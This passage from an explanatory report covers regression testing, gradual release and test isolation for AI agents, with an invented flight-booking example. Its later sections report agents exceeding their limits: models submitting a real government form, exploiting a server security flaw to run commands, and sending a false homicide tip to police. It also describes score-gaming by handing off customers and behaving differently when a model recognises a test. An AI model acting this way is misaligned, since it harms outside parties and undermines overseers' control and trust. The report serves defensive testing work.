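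The full fault suite covers many more kinds of failure. *AgentCheck* has 12 types of fault with ten scenarios each, so one pass takes 120 runs. The five agents it tested passed between 77 and 105 of them. They did worst on the four data-quality faults, such as stale or conflicting values, where they passed an average of 4.2 to 5.2 scenarios out of ten. A gate that required every test to pass would have blocked all five agents, so the gate should compare the new version with the current one. A nightly run tests a whole day's changes together, so after a failure the team may need several more rounds of testing to find the change responsible.

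### Gradual release and rollback

In a gradual release, often called a canary release, the new version first serves a small share of customers while the old version serves the rest. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding beforehand what result will stop the release and who has the authority to stop it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests automatically returning to the old version in response to triggers such as an abnormal pattern of tool calls.

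A gradual release is unlikely to reveal rare errors. If the agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, 5% of its traffic is about 117 tasks a week. At the 0.9% rate of silent corruption estimated in the previous section, those tasks would include about one case, or about two if the rate doubled. The team would notice if flight searches stopped working, but not if silent corruption became twice as common.

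Satisfaction scores can also mislead. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe five agents at the bank Nubank. They warn that an agent can raise its score by passing difficult customers to human staff, so a team also has to watch the share of customers the agent helps without a person.

Going back to the old version does not undo the changes the new version has already made to reservations. For agents that change records, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* therefore suggests that a person approve each action, or that the new version run in shadow mode. In shadow mode, as Zhou describes it, the new version runs alongside the existing process, and the team records its output without acting on it. This protects customers but does not work well for long conversations. Once the shadow agent asks a different question from the live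 one, the customer's next reply no longer answers the shadow agent's question. The shadow agent also cannot change a real reservation, so the team cannot observe how it handles a change that fails.

### One change in all four tiers

Suppose the airline's search team renames the field "departure" to "departs_local". The search tool will send both names for two weeks and then only the new one. A developer adapts the flight agent's harness and adds the line "Treat departs_local as the authoritative departure time." to the prompt. The figures in this example are invented.

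The developer updates the recorded search results to the new format and commits the change. A harness test fails within seconds, because the function that shortens search results still looks for departure times under their old name and drops them all. The developer corrects the function. The test would have passed with the old recordings, so every night the team checks for outdated recordings by comparing them with real responses from the search tool.

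The prompt has changed too, so the pipeline starts the small live suite. The new version passes 190 of 200 runs and the old one passed 192, a difference well within chance, so the pipeline merges the change. The small suite includes timeouts but no false values, so it could not have detected a problem with the new line.

The full suite runs that night. In the test where the search shows the 1:00 departure as 13:00, the agent fails two of five runs, although it normally passes 98% of the time. Two failures would be strong evidence if this were the only test, but the suite has 180. If the agent normally passes each of them 98% of the time, at least one test will fail twice by chance on about half of all nights. The result is inconclusive, so the team pays $15 for 50 new runs of each version.

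The old version passes 49 of its 50 runs and the new one passes 41. If the versions were equally reliable, a result at least this bad for the new one would occur about 0.8% of the time, so the pipeline holds the change. The developer reads the nine failed trajectories. In each one, the harness had returned a warning that the new reservation showed 1:00, and the agent had dismissed it because the prompt described the search result as authoritative.

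The team cannot hold the change for long, because in two weeks the old version will no longer find any departure times. The developer drops the prompt line and keeps the harness code. This version passes 49 of 50 runs of the fault test. Once it has also passed the rest of the suite, the team releases it to 5% of customers. The team has to finish the gradual release within the two weeks, while it can still go back to the old version.

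### Turning an incident into a test

Six weeks later, a customer misses a flight. A partner airline had filled "departs_local" with Universal Time, so a 19:00 departure from New York in May appeared as 23:00. The harness gave no warning, because the reservation system had copied the same wrong time. The team could respond as follows:

1. Stop the agent from booking the partner's flights, and contact customers who already have one.
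2. Save the trajectory and the tool results, without personal data.
3. Reduce the case to one search result with the wrong time zone, and confirm that the current version fails it.
4. Make the search tool state a time zone with every time, and make the harness reject any time without one.
5. Add the saved result to the harness tests, and add a live test in which the agent has to tell the customer that it cannot confirm the time.
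6. Look for the same mistake in other tools, such as the one that books airport transfers.

If the current version, which caused the incident, passes the new test, the test has not captured the problem. It is easy to skip checking this.

Anthropic's guide recommends that the team responsible for the incident write the test, which then stays in the suite. It also suggests measuring how long this takes and comparing the number of regressions found by the pipeline with the number found in production. OpenAI does something similar with alignment failures, in which a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend. *How we measure alignment* reports that the company often turns known failures into fixed tests and repeats them on later models.

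### Whether a failed test should block a release

AWS recommends a mandatory gate that blocks deployment when an agent gets worse at handling failures. Anthropic's guide also recommends a merge check, but the team that owns the change can approve it after a review. Neither source measures whether gates reduce harm. The case for a mandatory gate depends on four claims: changes cause regressions, the test suite detects them, failures in tests predict failures in production, and delaying deployment does less harm than it prevents.

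The regressions in Claude Code and the rising costs of Qwen Code leave little doubt that changes can make an agent worse, but most changes may be harmless. Suppose a gate catches 80% of regressions and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless changes. If one change in ten is harmful, the gate will block 8 harmful and 4.5 harmless changes out of every 100. If only one in fifty is harmful, the gate will block 1.6 harmful and 4.9 harmless changes. Three quarters of the blocks would be mistakes, and developers would soon stop taking blocks seriously.

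The claim that the suite detects regressions is the weakest of the four. Zhang and colleagues' suite missed a serious regression in production and both old bugs, and weeks of testing at Anthropic missed the harmful prompt line in Claude Code. A gate that catches only some regressions can still be worthwhile. The danger is that a team will treat a pass as proof of safety and skip the gradual release.

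There is some evidence that test results predict results in production. At Nubank, only versions with stable or better test scores go on to a trial with real customers, and Gupta and colleagues report a strong correlation between scores in simulated conversations and results in production. However, these scores measure general conversation quality, not how agents handle faults. In one of the five deployments, brief failures of requests to the model slightly lowered the share of customers helped without a person, which is the kind of problem fault tests are meant to predict.

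OpenAI found that models with better scores on one of its alignment tests also tended to do better in production. But models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more frequently in production than in comparable tests. If the same is true of fault tests, a gate can rely more on comparing two versions than on either version's failure rate.

Whether delaying a change does less harm than releasing it depends on the change. If false departure times affect 20 tasks a month, a fall from 98% to 82% on that test means about three more misled customers a month. But holding back the renamed field past its deadline would have broken every flight search. Some of the coding harnesses that Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied have up to 18 releases a week, so their developers cannot wait overnight for each one.

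The alternative is to make test results advisory and rely on fast rollback. Developers decide for themselves whether to release, and return to the old version at the first sign of trouble. This works well for an agent that only reads data and whose failures are obvious. It works badly for silent corruption, which may go unnoticed for weeks. In the personal-assistant system Wu studied, some failures stayed hidden for up to 60 days.

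A reasonable compromise is to block a change when it fails tests for harm that is hard to notice or undo, such as repeated payments and false confirmations, provided that the agent normally passes those tests nearly every time. Results can be advisory for read-only tasks and for quiet faults that the agent still often mishandles. Someone other than the author of the change should be able to override the block in an emergency, but only with a written reason and a date by which the test must pass again. If a team keeps overriding the same test, the test's owner should repair it or make it advisory.

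### Keeping test runs isolated

Test runs can interfere with each other. In an early version of Zhang and colleagues' experiment, orders placed during one run of the suite remained in the next, and tests that list a customer's orders failed. As a result, every injected fault seemed to have damaged unrelated components too. The researchers discovered the mistake by running the unchanged suite twice, a simple check for any team. Anthropic's sample program gives each test a fresh copy of the code and deletes the test files from that copy, so that the agent does not come across the checks it has to pass.

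Isolation from real systems is even more important in fault injection, because an agent with a broken tool may look for another way to finish its task, and a fault suite creates such situations hundreds of times a night. In October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several cases. In one, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after a practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. In another, Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's analysis tool, found a security flaw in the server, and used it to run commands and complete the calculation.

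Instructions alone do not reliably constrain an agent. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police while working on example tasks. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards reliably catch such behavior. It also moved some tests offline and dropped others. Its new blocking measures stopped every reported case in the company's tests, but this is weak evidence about cases nobody has seen yet.

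A test that runs on separate computers can still affect other people's systems if it can reach the internet. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, which protected the company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an additional safeguard from August, a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

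The flight agent's test network should block all outside connections by default, and the agent's passwords should work only in a simulated airline. Before each night's tests, a short script can try to reach the internet and the real reservation system from inside the test environment, and cancel the tests if either attempt succeeds. AWS leaves open whether to inject faults in a shared staging environment, where teams can find regressions faster, or in a separate one, which limits the damage from exploratory tests. A team could use staging for faults it already understands and first try new ones in the separate environment.

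Isolated tests rely on simulated services and recorded responses, which become outdated. Workloads change too, and *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) notes that a version tested on an earlier workload may not perform well on the current one. A team can update its recordings without giving the agent internet access by having a conventional program fetch new responses through a read-only account. Unlike an agent, the program will not look for another route if a request fails.
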